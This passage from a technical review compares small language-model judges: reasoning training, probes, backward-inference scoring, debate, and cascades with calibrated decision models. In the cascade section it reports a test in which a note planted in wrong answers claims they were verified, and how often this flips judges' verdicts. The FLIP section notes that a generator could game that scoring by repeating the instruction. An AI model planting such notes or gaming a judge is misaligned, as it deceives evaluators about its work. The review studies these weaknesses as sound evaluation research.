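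The bonus for longer reasoning lowered the judge's F1 from 75.1% to 71.3%, the loss described as "about 3%". Raw agreement stayed at 78.3%, so the judge was not wrong more often. F1 here appears to be an average over the possible verdicts. If so, the judge probably got worse at one of the rarer ones, such as ties. The judge's reasoning grew longer during training even without a bonus.

JudgeLRM was trained on prompts of at most 1,024 tokens, including the instructions, the question and both answers. Its gains therefore came entirely from short material, and a solution of several thousand tokens would be far longer than any answer it was trained to judge.

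In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) used far fewer examples to start training a judge. From 10,000 preference pairs, they kept those that a judge got wrong at least once in three attempts, then removed near-duplicates and doubtful labels. This left 707 pairs. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for each, and the small judge learned to imitate it.

Two alternative methods then improved the judge's reasoning. The first resembles JudgeLRM's training, with rewards for the right verdict, the right format and a good estimate of how much better the winning answer is. The second uses another model, the critic, to write reasoning for the opposite of the judge's verdict. DPO then trains the judge to prefer whichever reasoning supports the correct verdict. This method needs labels for which answer is better, but no human explanations.

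The table shows accuracy on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, a set of preference data.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.8% | 77.4% |
| Imitating the 707 examples | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuning on verdicts alone | 54.6% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning on correct reasoning and verdicts | 74.8% | 79.8% |
| Classifier reward model | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Think-J | 84.1% | 85.3% |

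The 707 examples alone produced half of Llama's improvement and a third of Qwen's. Think-J's lead over the next best method is small, at 0.2 and 1.8 points, and its reported scores come from whichever of the two training methods scored higher. But it is more consistent across the two models than the alternatives. Fine-tuning on verdicts alone worked well for Qwen and badly for Llama, and the opposite was true of the classifier.

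Training a Qwen judge to reason raised its accuracy from 57% to 79% on pairs chosen to be hard to tell apart, but only from 77% to 80% on mathematics and code. The Llama classifier, which writes no reasoning, scored 92% on mathematics and code, compared with 78% for Think-J. Huang and colleagues left out any reward for length because they had observed that longer thinking did not necessarily make their judges more accurate.

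### Judges that can do only one thing

Specialised training can make a judge worse at following other instructions. Huang and colleagues also asked the three fine-tuned judges to score Long-form RewardBench responses one at a time. Skywork-Critic gave invalid answers 74% of the time, Selene-Mini 71% and RISE 47%.

These failures evidently arose because Selene-Mini was asked for a score after training mostly on choosing between two responses. The length of the responses can't explain them, because Selene-Mini gave only 8% invalid answers when it had all four responses in one prompt, which is much more text. Anyone who downloads a specialised judge should therefore test it on the exact kind of verdict they need, and may also have to retrain it as generators improve.

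### Reading a score from the next token

A judge that is about to write a score assigns a probability to every possible next token. Normally the program picks one token and discards the rest of this information. With *probability-weighted scoring*, the evaluator keeps the probabilities of the permitted digits, rescales them to add up to 1, and takes the average:

$$\hat{s} = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{z_j}},$$

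where $z_k$ is the model's raw output for digit $k$.

Suppose a judge gives one response a 20% probability of a 3, 50% of a 4 and 30% of a 5. Its average score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. If another response gets 30%, 50% and 20%, its average is 3.9. The most likely digit is 4 for both, so a judge that wrote a single digit would probably give both a 4. Finer scores could help with long outputs of similar quality, where even strong judges lose accuracy by giving tied scores.

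This method also always produces a readable score, because the program considers only digits, and the score does not vary between runs. However, the judge cannot write out any checks before scoring, and the evaluator needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) tests the method on Qwen 3.6-27B, which is about twice the size of the largest small models discussed here. The judge rates critiques of arguments in subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy, where no program can check the answer. Human experts provide the labels. The main measure is a ranking error, which penalises the judge for ordering critiques differently from the experts.

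Before training, Qwen's error was 0.108 when it gave only a single-digit score and 0.100 when it reasoned first and the researchers averaged three attempts. Skipping the reasoning therefore raised its error only slightly. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, had errors of 0.065 without extended thinking and 0.050 with reasoning.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen on the experts' ratings. For each critique, they trained it towards a bell-shaped distribution of digits centred on the expert's rating, so small errors were penalised less than large ones. If they had trained only the average, the judge could, for instance, have produced 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9.

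Fine-tuning with three passes through the training data reduced the error on new critiques in all five ways of splitting the data, and closed about half the gap to Opus. On one split, the researchers also tried twelve passes with 262 training critiques. The error fell to 0.053, compared with 0.111 before training and 0.076 after three passes. That is a large gain from very little data, but it comes from a single split.

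The judge improved mostly at recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the untrained judge gave at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the model-written critiques that experts considered nearly worthless, and to 10% of equally poor human-written ones. Other judge models had filtered the model-written critiques before they entered the dataset, so the bad ones that remained were partly selected for their ability to fool a judge. After training, the judge gave none of the poor critiques in either group a score that high.

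The trained judge kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, which suggests that it had not simply learned to penalize a certain style. With Mandarin translations, it did worse than the untrained judge on two of the five splits, although the longer training run also improved those scores (from an error of 0.098 to 0.055). These results suggest that training on a few hundred expert ratings can make a judge less likely to overrate fluent but empty arguments. The method is untested on long reasoning traces.

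### Reading a score from inside the model

A model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) may contain information about an output's quality that does not appear in its written verdict. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes INSPECTOR, a system designed to extract this information.

Llama-3-8B first answered questions from GSM8K, MATH and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. DeepSeek-V3 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities: consistency with the question, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy. A small model then read the same grading prompts. INSPECTOR combines the small model's activations at each layer, usually by averaging them over all the tokens, and compresses the result to 50 numbers. A simple classifier, called a *probe*, learns to predict DeepSeek-V3's score from these numbers. The small model does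 not change and does not need to write anything.

Probing worked much better than prompting the same models for a verdict. When the task was to separate high scores (4 or 5) from low ones, Qwen3-0.6B had an average F1 of 52% when prompted and 78% with a probe. Fine-tuning the model on the same examples gave 50%, so the probe's advantage does not come only from having seen labelled data. Predicting the exact score was harder, and the probes typically reached an F1 of about 40% to 65%.

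These figures are rather uncertain, because the researchers balanced the scores by discarding most of the data. The fluency test on GSM8K, for example, contains only about 17 answers. DeepSeek-V3 supplied all the labels, so a good probe reproduces that model's judgments, including its mistakes.

The probes also did badly on unfamiliar questions. Li and colleagues trained probes for Qwen3-1.7B on one mathematics set and tested them on the other. F1 for separating high from low scores fell from 72–93% to 24–63%, or from an average of about 80% to about 46%, although they call these results comparable. Because two fifths of the answers had high scores, a classifier that always predicted "low" would get about 45%. Prompting Qwen3-1.7B directly gave 52%, so the probes were probably worse than an ordinary verdict on a new set of questions. A probe may still be useful for sorting large amounts of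 similar material, such as training data from a single source.

INSPECTOR provides some evidence on whether small judges fail at reading answers or at writing verdicts. If a probe can find information about quality that the written verdict lacks, the model extracted more from the answer than it included in its verdict. But the answers had at most 512 tokens, so this does not show that the same happens with long ones.

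### Reconstructing the question from the answer

In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) replace judging with a task that may be easier for small models. Their method, FLIP, gives the model only the response and has it infer the instruction that most plausibly produced it. A program then scores the response by the word overlap between the inferred instruction and the real one.

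Suppose the real instruction is "Explain how bread rises". The model might infer "Explain why bread rises" from a good response. Three of the four words in each instruction match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. If the response is a recipe, the model might infer "Give a recipe for bread". Only "bread" matches, out of five words in the inferred instruction and four in the real one, so F1 is 0.22.

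Wang and colleagues tested FLIP with 13 models of up to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2, where the judge must pick the best of four responses, so random choice would be right 25% of the time.

| Subset | Scoring each response | Comparing pairs | Ranking all four | FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 19.5% | 24.2% | 27.3% | 59.6% |
| Factual accuracy | 16.4% | 20.0% | 19.5% | 27.9% |
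| Following precise instructions | 12.2% | 17.2% | 18.0% | 23.3% |
| Mathematics | 21.2% | 17.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% |

FLIP scored on average 79.6% higher than ordinary judging, but this is a relative gain over methods that mostly did worse than chance. Some of their scores are probably so low because the model gave no verdict. For example, Qwen3-4B picked the right mathematical answer only 3% of the time when ranking all four answers, perhaps because it reached the 512-token limit before it finished. FLIP itself is clearly better than chance only at spotting off-topic responses.

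One would expect this from the method. In the cyclist example, the worked answer of 22.5 km/h is wrong, but it contains enough detail for anyone to reconstruct the question. FLIP would score it high, and would probably score the correct answer, "20 km/h", low because it contains almost no clues. A factual error lowers the score only if it changes the apparent question. For example, if someone asks which animal symbolises the United States and the response is about pandas, the model may infer a question about China.

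FLIP also needs adjustment for harmful requests, where a good response refuses to follow the instruction. A generator could cheat by repeating the instruction in its response. FLIP still did better than the other methods when the researchers added a paraphrase of the instruction to bad responses. However, the researchers did not train a generator to exploit this weakness.

FLIP's advantage over ordinary judging was largest when all four responses were long, although the paper shows this only in a chart. This matters for the training mismatch because the model has to read the response to infer the instruction. If small models couldn't read longer text, FLIP should have lost its advantage on long responses. FLIP also asks the model to write only a single short instruction, which is well within what instruction tuning teaches. The result therefore fits the idea that small judges have more trouble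 checking a longer response and expressing a verdict than reading the response.

It is only weak evidence for that idea, however. Recognising the topic of a response takes much less careful reading than finding a wrong step, and extra length makes the topic easier to recognise. Most responses in RewardBench 2 are also short, so even those in the "long" group are probably much shorter than a typical reasoning trace.

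FLIP also produced modest gains as a training signal. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 62.3% on five benchmarks before this training. Training with ordinary scores from Qwen3-1.7B raised the average to 63.5%, and training with FLIP scores from Qwen3-1.7B instead raised it to 64.6%.

### Several judges voting

Three judges that make different mistakes can correct one another. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

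$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%.$$

Laddha and colleagues tried all ten possible panels of three from their five best judges. The best panel was 89.61% accurate, only 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone, and the worst was 88.82% accurate. Three votes take at least three times as much computation as one, so the gain was too small to justify using a panel.

Voting failed because the judges mostly made the same errors. Some of these apparent errors probably came from wrong labels in HellaSwag, which no vote could fix. A panel of judges with more varied weaknesses might gain more from voting, but Laddha and colleagues point out that choosing such a panel requires knowing which items each judge gets wrong.

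### Why debate helped in one study and hurt in another

In a debate, the judges also read each other's reasons and can change their minds. Bi et al. and Laddha et al. used similar procedures, in which three judges give independent verdicts, then criticise one another's reasoning and revise their own. If they still disagree, the majority decides. Bi et al. used three copies of one model, each prompted to be a different kind of reasoner (logical, deductive or "robust"). Laddha et al. used either three copies of one model at different temperatures or three different models.

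The table shows the debates between copies of one model. Figures for Bi and colleagues are averages over three MATH subjects.

| Study | Model | One judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues (no reference answer) | Qwen3-4B | 71% | 84% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 62% | 85% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 69% | 87% |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 71% | 72% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 71% |
| | Phi-4 | 70% | 68% |
| Laddha and colleagues (correct answer in the prompt) | Qwen3-4B | 87.8% | 87.0% |
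| | Phi-4-mini | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 76.4% | 75.6% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.5% | 63.0% |

Qwen3-4B appears in both studies, gaining 13 points in one and losing almost one in the other, so the choice of model can't fully explain the conflicting results. The most likely reason for the difference is the reference answer. A judge that can see the correct answer gains little from the other judges' arguments, but those arguments can still lead it to abandon a correct verdict. When three copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at first, the others' wrong reasoning changed a correct judge's verdict in 35% to 40% of cases. Accuracy fell further when Qwen3-4B debated with two weaker models, to 84.5%, which is 3.3 points below its accuracy alone.

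Without a reference answer, the judges have to work out the answer themselves, and one judge's solution can expose a mistake that the others missed. The gains came mostly from rejecting more wrong answers. With debate, Qwen3-14B rejected 77% of wrong answers, up from 41%.

Debate without a reference didn't improve Gemma 3 4B's verdicts and made those of Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4 slightly worse, so the missing reference can't be the full explanation. The smaller Qwen3 models may have had more unused ability, since debate brought them close to the largest Qwen3 models and their reasoning mode had not.

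The role prompts probably don't explain the gain either. Each one made Qwen3-8B a worse judge when used alone, yet this model gained the most from debate. Laddha and colleagues tested other role prompts on single judges that could see the correct answer. Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by only 0.08 points across six roles, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 10 points when it was told to be lenient.

Going from one judge to a debate changes the number of verdicts, the prompts and the amount of discussion together. Comparing the majority of the judges' first verdicts with the majority of their final ones would show how much the discussion adds. That would help in deciding whether the discussion justifies the extra text, since every judge in a debate has to write at least two explanations and read those of the other two.

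Bi and colleagues emphasise that three copies of Qwen3-14B debating each other outperformed the best large judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their percentages are consistent with a lead of about seven answers out of 500, which could easily be chance. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so a single verdict from it would take much less computation than the debate, provided the machine has enough memory to hold the model.

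## Using a cheap judge first and a stronger one for uncertain cases

A small judge that often errs can still be useful if most of its errors are among its low-confidence verdicts. An evaluator can then accept the confident verdicts and send only the remaining cases to a stronger judge. Researchers call this *escalation*, or a cascade.

### The rule and its arithmetic

The cheap judge gives each output a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence reaches a threshold chosen in advance, say 0.9, the verdict stands. Otherwise the output goes to the stronger judge, usually without the first verdict, and the stronger judge's decision is final.

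Let $k$ be the share of cases the cheap judge keeps, $a_{\text{kept}}$ its accuracy on them, and $b_{\text{esc}}$ the strong judge's accuracy on the escalated cases. The total accuracy is

$$A = k\,a_{\text{kept}} + (1-k)\,b_{\text{esc}}.$$

If the cheap judge charges $c$ per case and the strong judge charges $C$, the cost relative to using the strong judge for everything is

$$\frac{c + (1-k)\,C}{C} = \frac{c}{C} + (1-k).$$

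Suppose the cheap judge decides 80% of cases and is right on 90% of them, then passes the other 20% to the strong judge, which is right on 75% of those. Total accuracy is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 87%. If the strong judge would be right on 91% of the cases the cheap judge decided, its accuracy on all cases would be 87.8%. If the cheap judge costs 1% as much per case as the strong one, the cascade costs 1% + 20% = 21% as much as using the strong judge alone and loses 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

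That loss comes entirely from the kept cases, since the strong judge decides the escalated ones either way. In general, the loss is $k(b_{\text{kept}} - a_{\text{kept}})$, where $b_{\text{kept}}$ is the strong judge's accuracy on the kept cases. A cascade is more accurate than the strong judge alone if the cheap judge is more accurate than the strong one on the cases it keeps.

Suppose the outputs get longer, and the cheap judge's accuracy on the cases it keeps falls to 75% while its confidence stays the same. Total accuracy drops to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 75%. The cascade still escalates 20% of cases and its cost stays at 21%, so neither figure reveals the drop. If confidence had fallen too, the cascade would have sent more cases to the strong judge, and the higher cost would have been a warning.

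### Calibration

A judge is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $n$ verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|,$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ verdicts with accuracy $\text{acc}_m$ and average confidence $\text{conf}_m$. A judge that always reports 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.15. According to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), LLM judges tend to be overconfident in this way.

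Escalation depends on whether the judge is more confident in its correct verdicts than in its wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A judge that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. Escalation can also work with a badly calibrated judge. If the judge reports 99% confidence on its correct verdicts and 95% on its wrong ones, a threshold of 97% catches every error. Researchers measure this ranking with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

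*Trust or Escalate* (2024) found that even a weaker judge may accurately predict when people will agree with it. It describes a chain of increasingly strong judges in which uncertain cases pass to the next judge, with confidence thresholds chosen to guarantee a given level of agreement with people. The guarantee presumably holds only if new cases resemble those used to choose the thresholds.

### Decision models and who makes them

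Much of the recent evidence on escalation comes from decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. TypeSafe AI announced Jev, the first model to be called a decision model, in September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), written by the company's founder, describes a training method called reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions.

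TypeSafe has not published Jev's size, so Jev may not be a small model. Other developers soon released models with the same interface, and *To Jev or Not to Jev* compares 14 of them. The table shows some of these and one ordinary LLM judge. The last column gives results for when the wrong answer included a note to the evaluator that the answer had been checked and was correct.

| Judge | Maker | Parameters | JudgeBench accuracy | ECE | Correct verdicts reversed by the note |
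|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | Jared Palmer | 4 billion | 67% | 0.058 | 32% |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | Perplexity | 4.5 billion | 70% | 0.041 | 17% |
| Clef-flash | Cloudflare | 9 billion | 68% | 0.093 | 40% |
| DReX v1.5 | Nace AI | 9 billion | 69% | 0.112 | 18% |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 27 billion | 76% | 0.132 | 18% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | Perplexity | 27 billion | 81% | 0.038 | 5% |
| DReX-Max | Nace AI | 27 billion | 84% | 0.024 | 0% |
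| Jev 1.14 | TypeSafe | not published | 82% | 0.019 | 23% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | OpenAI | not published | 84% | 0.075 | 2% |

On five benchmarks, five of the 14 decision models, including Jev, were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning. None of these five models is known to be small. The models with 4 to 9 billion parameters all scored 70% or less on JudgeBench.

If the planted note reverses a verdict and the first judge is confident in the reversed verdict, the case never reaches the stronger judge. The note reversed 77% of the correct verdicts of Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary small judge that did even worse than the decision models.

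### Jev as the first judge

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares Jev 1.13, an earlier version, with 16 other judges on 5,172 judgements. The main comparison is with GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, the most expensive judge in the study.

| Task | Jev | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences (RewardBench) | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Whether the evidence supports an answer (HaluEval) | 87.3% | 88.4% |
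| Whether a final answer matches a reference | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| Which answer is objectively correct (JudgeBench) | 78.6% | 93.1% |
| Pairs whose wrong answer is more elaborately written (RM-Bench) | 76.6% | 90.1% |

Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgements, 0.36% of GPT-6's $12.18. The comparison with GPT-6 makes this saving look especially large, because GPT-5.6 Sol cost half as much as GPT-6 and was 1.1 points more accurate over the three public benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol still cost about 140 times as much as Jev.

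Jev scored close to GPT-6 when it could judge an answer from the text alone, but fell behind when it had to derive or check a result. It trailed by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. Some benchmark labels were wrong, so the researchers rechecked disputed items without seeing the labels. By their verdicts, Jev was still close on RewardBench and HaluEval, trailing by 3.0 and 2.5 points, but it trailed by 16 on JudgeBench.

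Li and colleagues work at Carnegie Mellon University. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a centre at the university helped fund their study, and OpenAI, which makes GPT-6, let them use its models for free. Shreyas Subramanian, who wrote *To Jev or Not to Jev*, works at Scale AI, an AI company. Neither paper reports a tie to TypeSafe.

#### What escalation recovered

On the three public benchmarks, Jev's confidence was at least 0.9 on 77% of items. Jev scored 94.7% on those items, and GPT-6 scored 94.4%. On the remaining 23%, Jev scored 67.7% and GPT-6 scored 75.0%. According to the formula, a cascade that sends only the remaining 23% to GPT-6 would score 0.77 × 94.7 + 0.23 × 75.0, or about 90.2%, slightly above GPT-6's 90.0% alone.

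The cost formula is less accurate. It predicts that the cascade would cost about 24% as much as GPT-6, but it cost 33% as much. The formula assumes that every case costs the same, but Jev was unsure most often about JudgeBench pairs (65% of them), which cost more than average to judge. A cascade for long outputs could also cost more than predicted if the longest outputs are the ones it escalates.

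Li and colleagues then tested thresholds they had fixed in advance, using about 100 labelled pairs each time. The lower two rows come from a live test on new pairs. They chose these pairs because Jev was weak on that kind of task.

| Test | Pairs | Escalated | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1,340 | 25% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
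| JudgeBench, GPT-4o's answers | 270 | 65% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| PPE, answers checked by program | 400 | 68% | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, Claude's answers | 170 | 89% | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 91% |

The cascade was at most a point less accurate than GPT-6 in every test, but it saved much less money where Jev was weak. An earlier version of the paper reported that the cascade kept 99.4% of GPT-6's accuracy at 57% of its fee, based on 510 of the RewardBench and JudgeBench pairs, about half from each. On all 1,610 pairs (83% from RewardBench), the cascade is 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of its fee. The results changed mainly because the mix of tasks changed.

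The cascade's 1.3-point lead over GPT-6 on RewardBench may also be partly due to wrong labels. On the 400 pairs that the researchers partly rechecked, Jev was 1.3 points behind GPT-6 by the original labels and 3.0 points behind by the corrected ones. That 1.7-point shift is larger than the cascade's lead.

### Errors that both judges make

A stronger judge can't correct a mistake it also makes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, on 5,003 verdicts about whether, or how well, a piece of writing met one rubric criterion. They compared Jev and Perplexity's decision model with three inexpensive LLM judges, using human labels.

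Jev's accuracy differed significantly from an LLM judge's in only 8 of 27 comparisons, and Jev was more accurate in four of those. It judged the whole set for about six cents, and the LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much.

However, the judges mostly failed on the same items. When Jev made one of its most confident errors, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Even with the best thresholds chosen after the fact, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. With more expensive models as the second judge, the largest gain was 1.7 points. Shared errors limit cascades just as they limit panels of small judges.

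If both judges make the same mistakes, a cascade can keep 99% of the strong judge's accuracy and still disagree with people on many cases. On JudgeBench, Li and colleagues found less overlap between the judges' mistakes. GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that Jev got wrong, probably because these were problems that a reasoning model could solve. Escalation therefore seems more promising for checking answers than for judging quality against a rubric.

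### When the first judge really is small

Of the judges that *To Jev or Not to Jev* tests in a cascade, only Kev-4B is known to be small. The stronger judge in the results below was Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Subramanian set each threshold on 30% of the questions, aiming to stay within one point of Opus, and tested it on the rest.

| First judge | Test | First judge alone | Escalated | Cascade | Opus alone |
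|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | JudgeBench | 65% | 67% | 90% | 94% |
| Kev-4B | LLMBar | 78% | 80% | 91% | 92% |
| Kev-4B | RewardBench 2 | 69% | 16% | 73% | 91% |
| Jev 1.14 | JudgeBench | 82% | 60% | 92% | 94% |
| Jev 1.14 | LLMBar | 88% | 10% | 91% | 92% |
| Jev 1.14 | RewardBench 2 | 82% | 0% | 82% | 91% |

On LLMBar, Kev-4B had to escalate eight times as many cases as Jev to reach almost the same accuracy. Its calibration was respectable on average, with an ECE close to that of Claude Haiku 5.5, an inexpensive LLM judge. But its confidence predicted which verdicts were wrong less well than Jev's did, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81 across benchmarks, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for Jev.

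The RewardBench 2 rows show the silent failure from the worked example occurring in practice. The 78 questions used to set the threshold were easier than the test questions, so the threshold came out too low. Kev-4B's cascade finished 17 points below Opus, and Jev escalated nothing and finished 8.5 points below. The low escalation rates would have seemed like a good sign to anyone without labels for the test questions.

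A cascade saves few calls to the stronger judge when its first judge performs near chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, describes one such cascade, which had to escalate 92% to 100% of the items to meet a 97% retention requirement.

#### A better first judge or a cheaper one

The table shows what 1,000 JudgeBench verdicts cost in the same study. Kev-4B runs on a laptop, so the table lists what Jev's provider would charge for the same text.

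| Judge | Accuracy, one order | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 63% | $0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70% | $0.29 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84% | $3.29 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93% | $6.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 95% | $13.33 |

Kev-4B costs 0.7% as much as Opus, and Haiku costs 2.2% as much. In a cascade that ends with Opus, replacing Kev-4B with Haiku would pay for itself if it lowered the escalation rate by about 1.5 percentage points. Subramanian didn't test Haiku in a cascade, so we don't know whether it would. But the first judge accounts for so little of the total cost that how reliable its confidence is matters far more than its price. A local judge may still be worth choosing for confidentiality, though escalation sends some of the text to an outside company.

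When many outputs answer the same question, it can be better to have the strong model write one reference answer than to send it the uncertain cases. Subramanian had judges pick the best of 16 answers to questions with a single right answer. With a reference written by GPT-5.6, Kev-4B picked a correct answer 87% of the time and Jev 91%. GPT-5.6 with reasoning also reached 91% when it scored every answer itself. The reference and 16 verdicts from a cheap judge cost about half a cent per question, compared with about eight cents for GPT-5.6's own scoring.

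### Confidence on long or unfamiliar outputs

*To Jev or Not to Jev* found that Jev and Perplexity's 27-billion-parameter model both scored 70.8% on 243 of the long-context items from Tang and colleagues. GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 81.3%, and Kev-4B scored 55.6%.

The lead over Kev-4B comes partly from 27 items that were too long for it and counted as errors. On the 216 items short enough for it, Kev-4B scored 62.5% and the two leading decision models scored about 69%. Jev's score also fell as inputs got longer, from 78% at 4,000 tokens to 61% at 32,000, although each length has only 40 to 60 items. TypeSafe AI offers longer context as an experimental feature that it does not vouch for in production, according to *Jev*, its post announcing version 1.14.

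Escalating these items to Opus would have helped little. Although Opus was the strongest judge on JudgeBench, it scored only 71.8% on the long-context items, one point above Jev.

The test measured accuracy but not whether confidence fell along with it. The study's calibration figures evidently come from four other benchmarks with much shorter inputs, since the number of verdicts matches those benchmarks exactly. The inputs in *JEV-as-a-Judge* were no longer than about 3,600 tokens. So neither study shows whether a threshold that works on short outputs still works on outputs of 10,000 tokens.

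Better evidence exists about outputs that are unfamiliar in other ways, and most of it is discouraging. Li and colleagues used their procedure with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier as the first judge, taking the gap between its two scores as its confidence. With the same threshold, the cascade scored 2.8 points above GPT-6 on RewardBench but 6.7 points below it on JudgeBench. Jev similarly lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench when the second judge was GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a third of the labelled pairs used to set these thresholds came from JudgeBench.

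Elaborate wrong answers made Jev confidently wrong more often. When its confidence was at least 0.9, it erred on 7.9% of RM-Bench pairs in which the worse answer was more elaborate, compared with 1.5% of pairs in which the better answer was. With a stricter threshold of 0.99, the cascade matched GPT-6 on the harder pairs, but it escalated 76% of them.

Jev's confidence was uninformative on free-text replies with no reference or source document. It agreed with the human labels on 53.5% of 200 replies, about the rate expected from guessing, with an average confidence of 0.91 and an AUROC of 0.50. Escalating these replies to GPT-5.4 would not have made the verdicts reliable, because GPT-5.4 agreed with only 56% of the labels and was even more confident.

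An evaluator can try to correct a judge's confidence with *temperature scaling*, which fits one number on labelled data to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. Li and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each of three benchmarks on a few dozen items. The corrections improved Jev's probabilities on new HaluEval items but worsened them on RewardBench and JudgeBench. Using a correction on a different task is probably riskier still. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of judge confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another.

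Kev-4B did better on the records of web agents, which *To Jev or Not to Jev* also covers. Its estimated probability of success separated successful runs from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.93 for Opus. Its high-confidence verdicts, which a cascade relies on, were less reliable. With a threshold strict enough that 82% of the runs it passed were real successes, it recognised only 29% of all successes, whereas GPT-5.6 with reasoning recognised 65% at about the same precision.

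The most direct evidence on small judges and reasoning traces comes from the "certain" and "uncertain" replies that Tu and colleagues collected. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to Natural Questions, seeing the reasoning made it more confident and its confident verdicts less accurate. If an evaluator had escalated every "uncertain" reply, 42% of the answers would have been escalated when the judge saw only the answers, and 33% of the rest would have been correct. When the judge also saw the reasoning, only 12% would have been escalated, and 25% of the rest would have been correct.

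## Testing a judge against human labels and correcting its errors

A judge that agrees with human labels 80% of the time can still rank two generators wrongly if it makes different errors on each generator's outputs. A single agreement figure doesn't show whether it does.

Suppose two models answer questions that have definite answers, and each is right two thirds of the time. One gives short answers and the other writes out long reasoning. The judge passes 90% of the right answers from both. It passes 30% of the wrong answers from the short-answer model and 50% of those from the long-reasoning model, perhaps because the working makes them more persuasive. The two pass rates are

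$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.9+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.3 = 70\%, \qquad \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.9+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.5 = 76.7\%.$$

The models are equally good, so the judge's errors cause the whole 6.7-point gap. The long-reasoning model would still score 70% if it were right only half the time. Across both models, the judge agrees with the labels on exactly 80% of outputs.

Overall agreement can also hide a failure to catch rare faults. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested language models as checkers for BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. The models agreed with the majority of human judges 93.7% to 95.3% of the time, compared with 93.4% for a panel of five people. But people rejected only 5.5% of the pairs, so a checker that approved everything would be right 94.5% of the time. The models found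 9% to 20% of the rejected pairs, while a single person found 47% but also raised many false alarms.

### Recovering the true rate

To correct a pass rate, an evaluator needs two figures from outputs that people have labelled. *Sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of right answers that the judge passes. *Specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a model's true rate of right answers is $\theta$, the judge's pass rate is

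$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta),$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges. In the example, sensitivity is 0.9 for both models, and specificity is 0.7 for the short-answer model and 0.5 for the long-reasoning one. The corrected rates are

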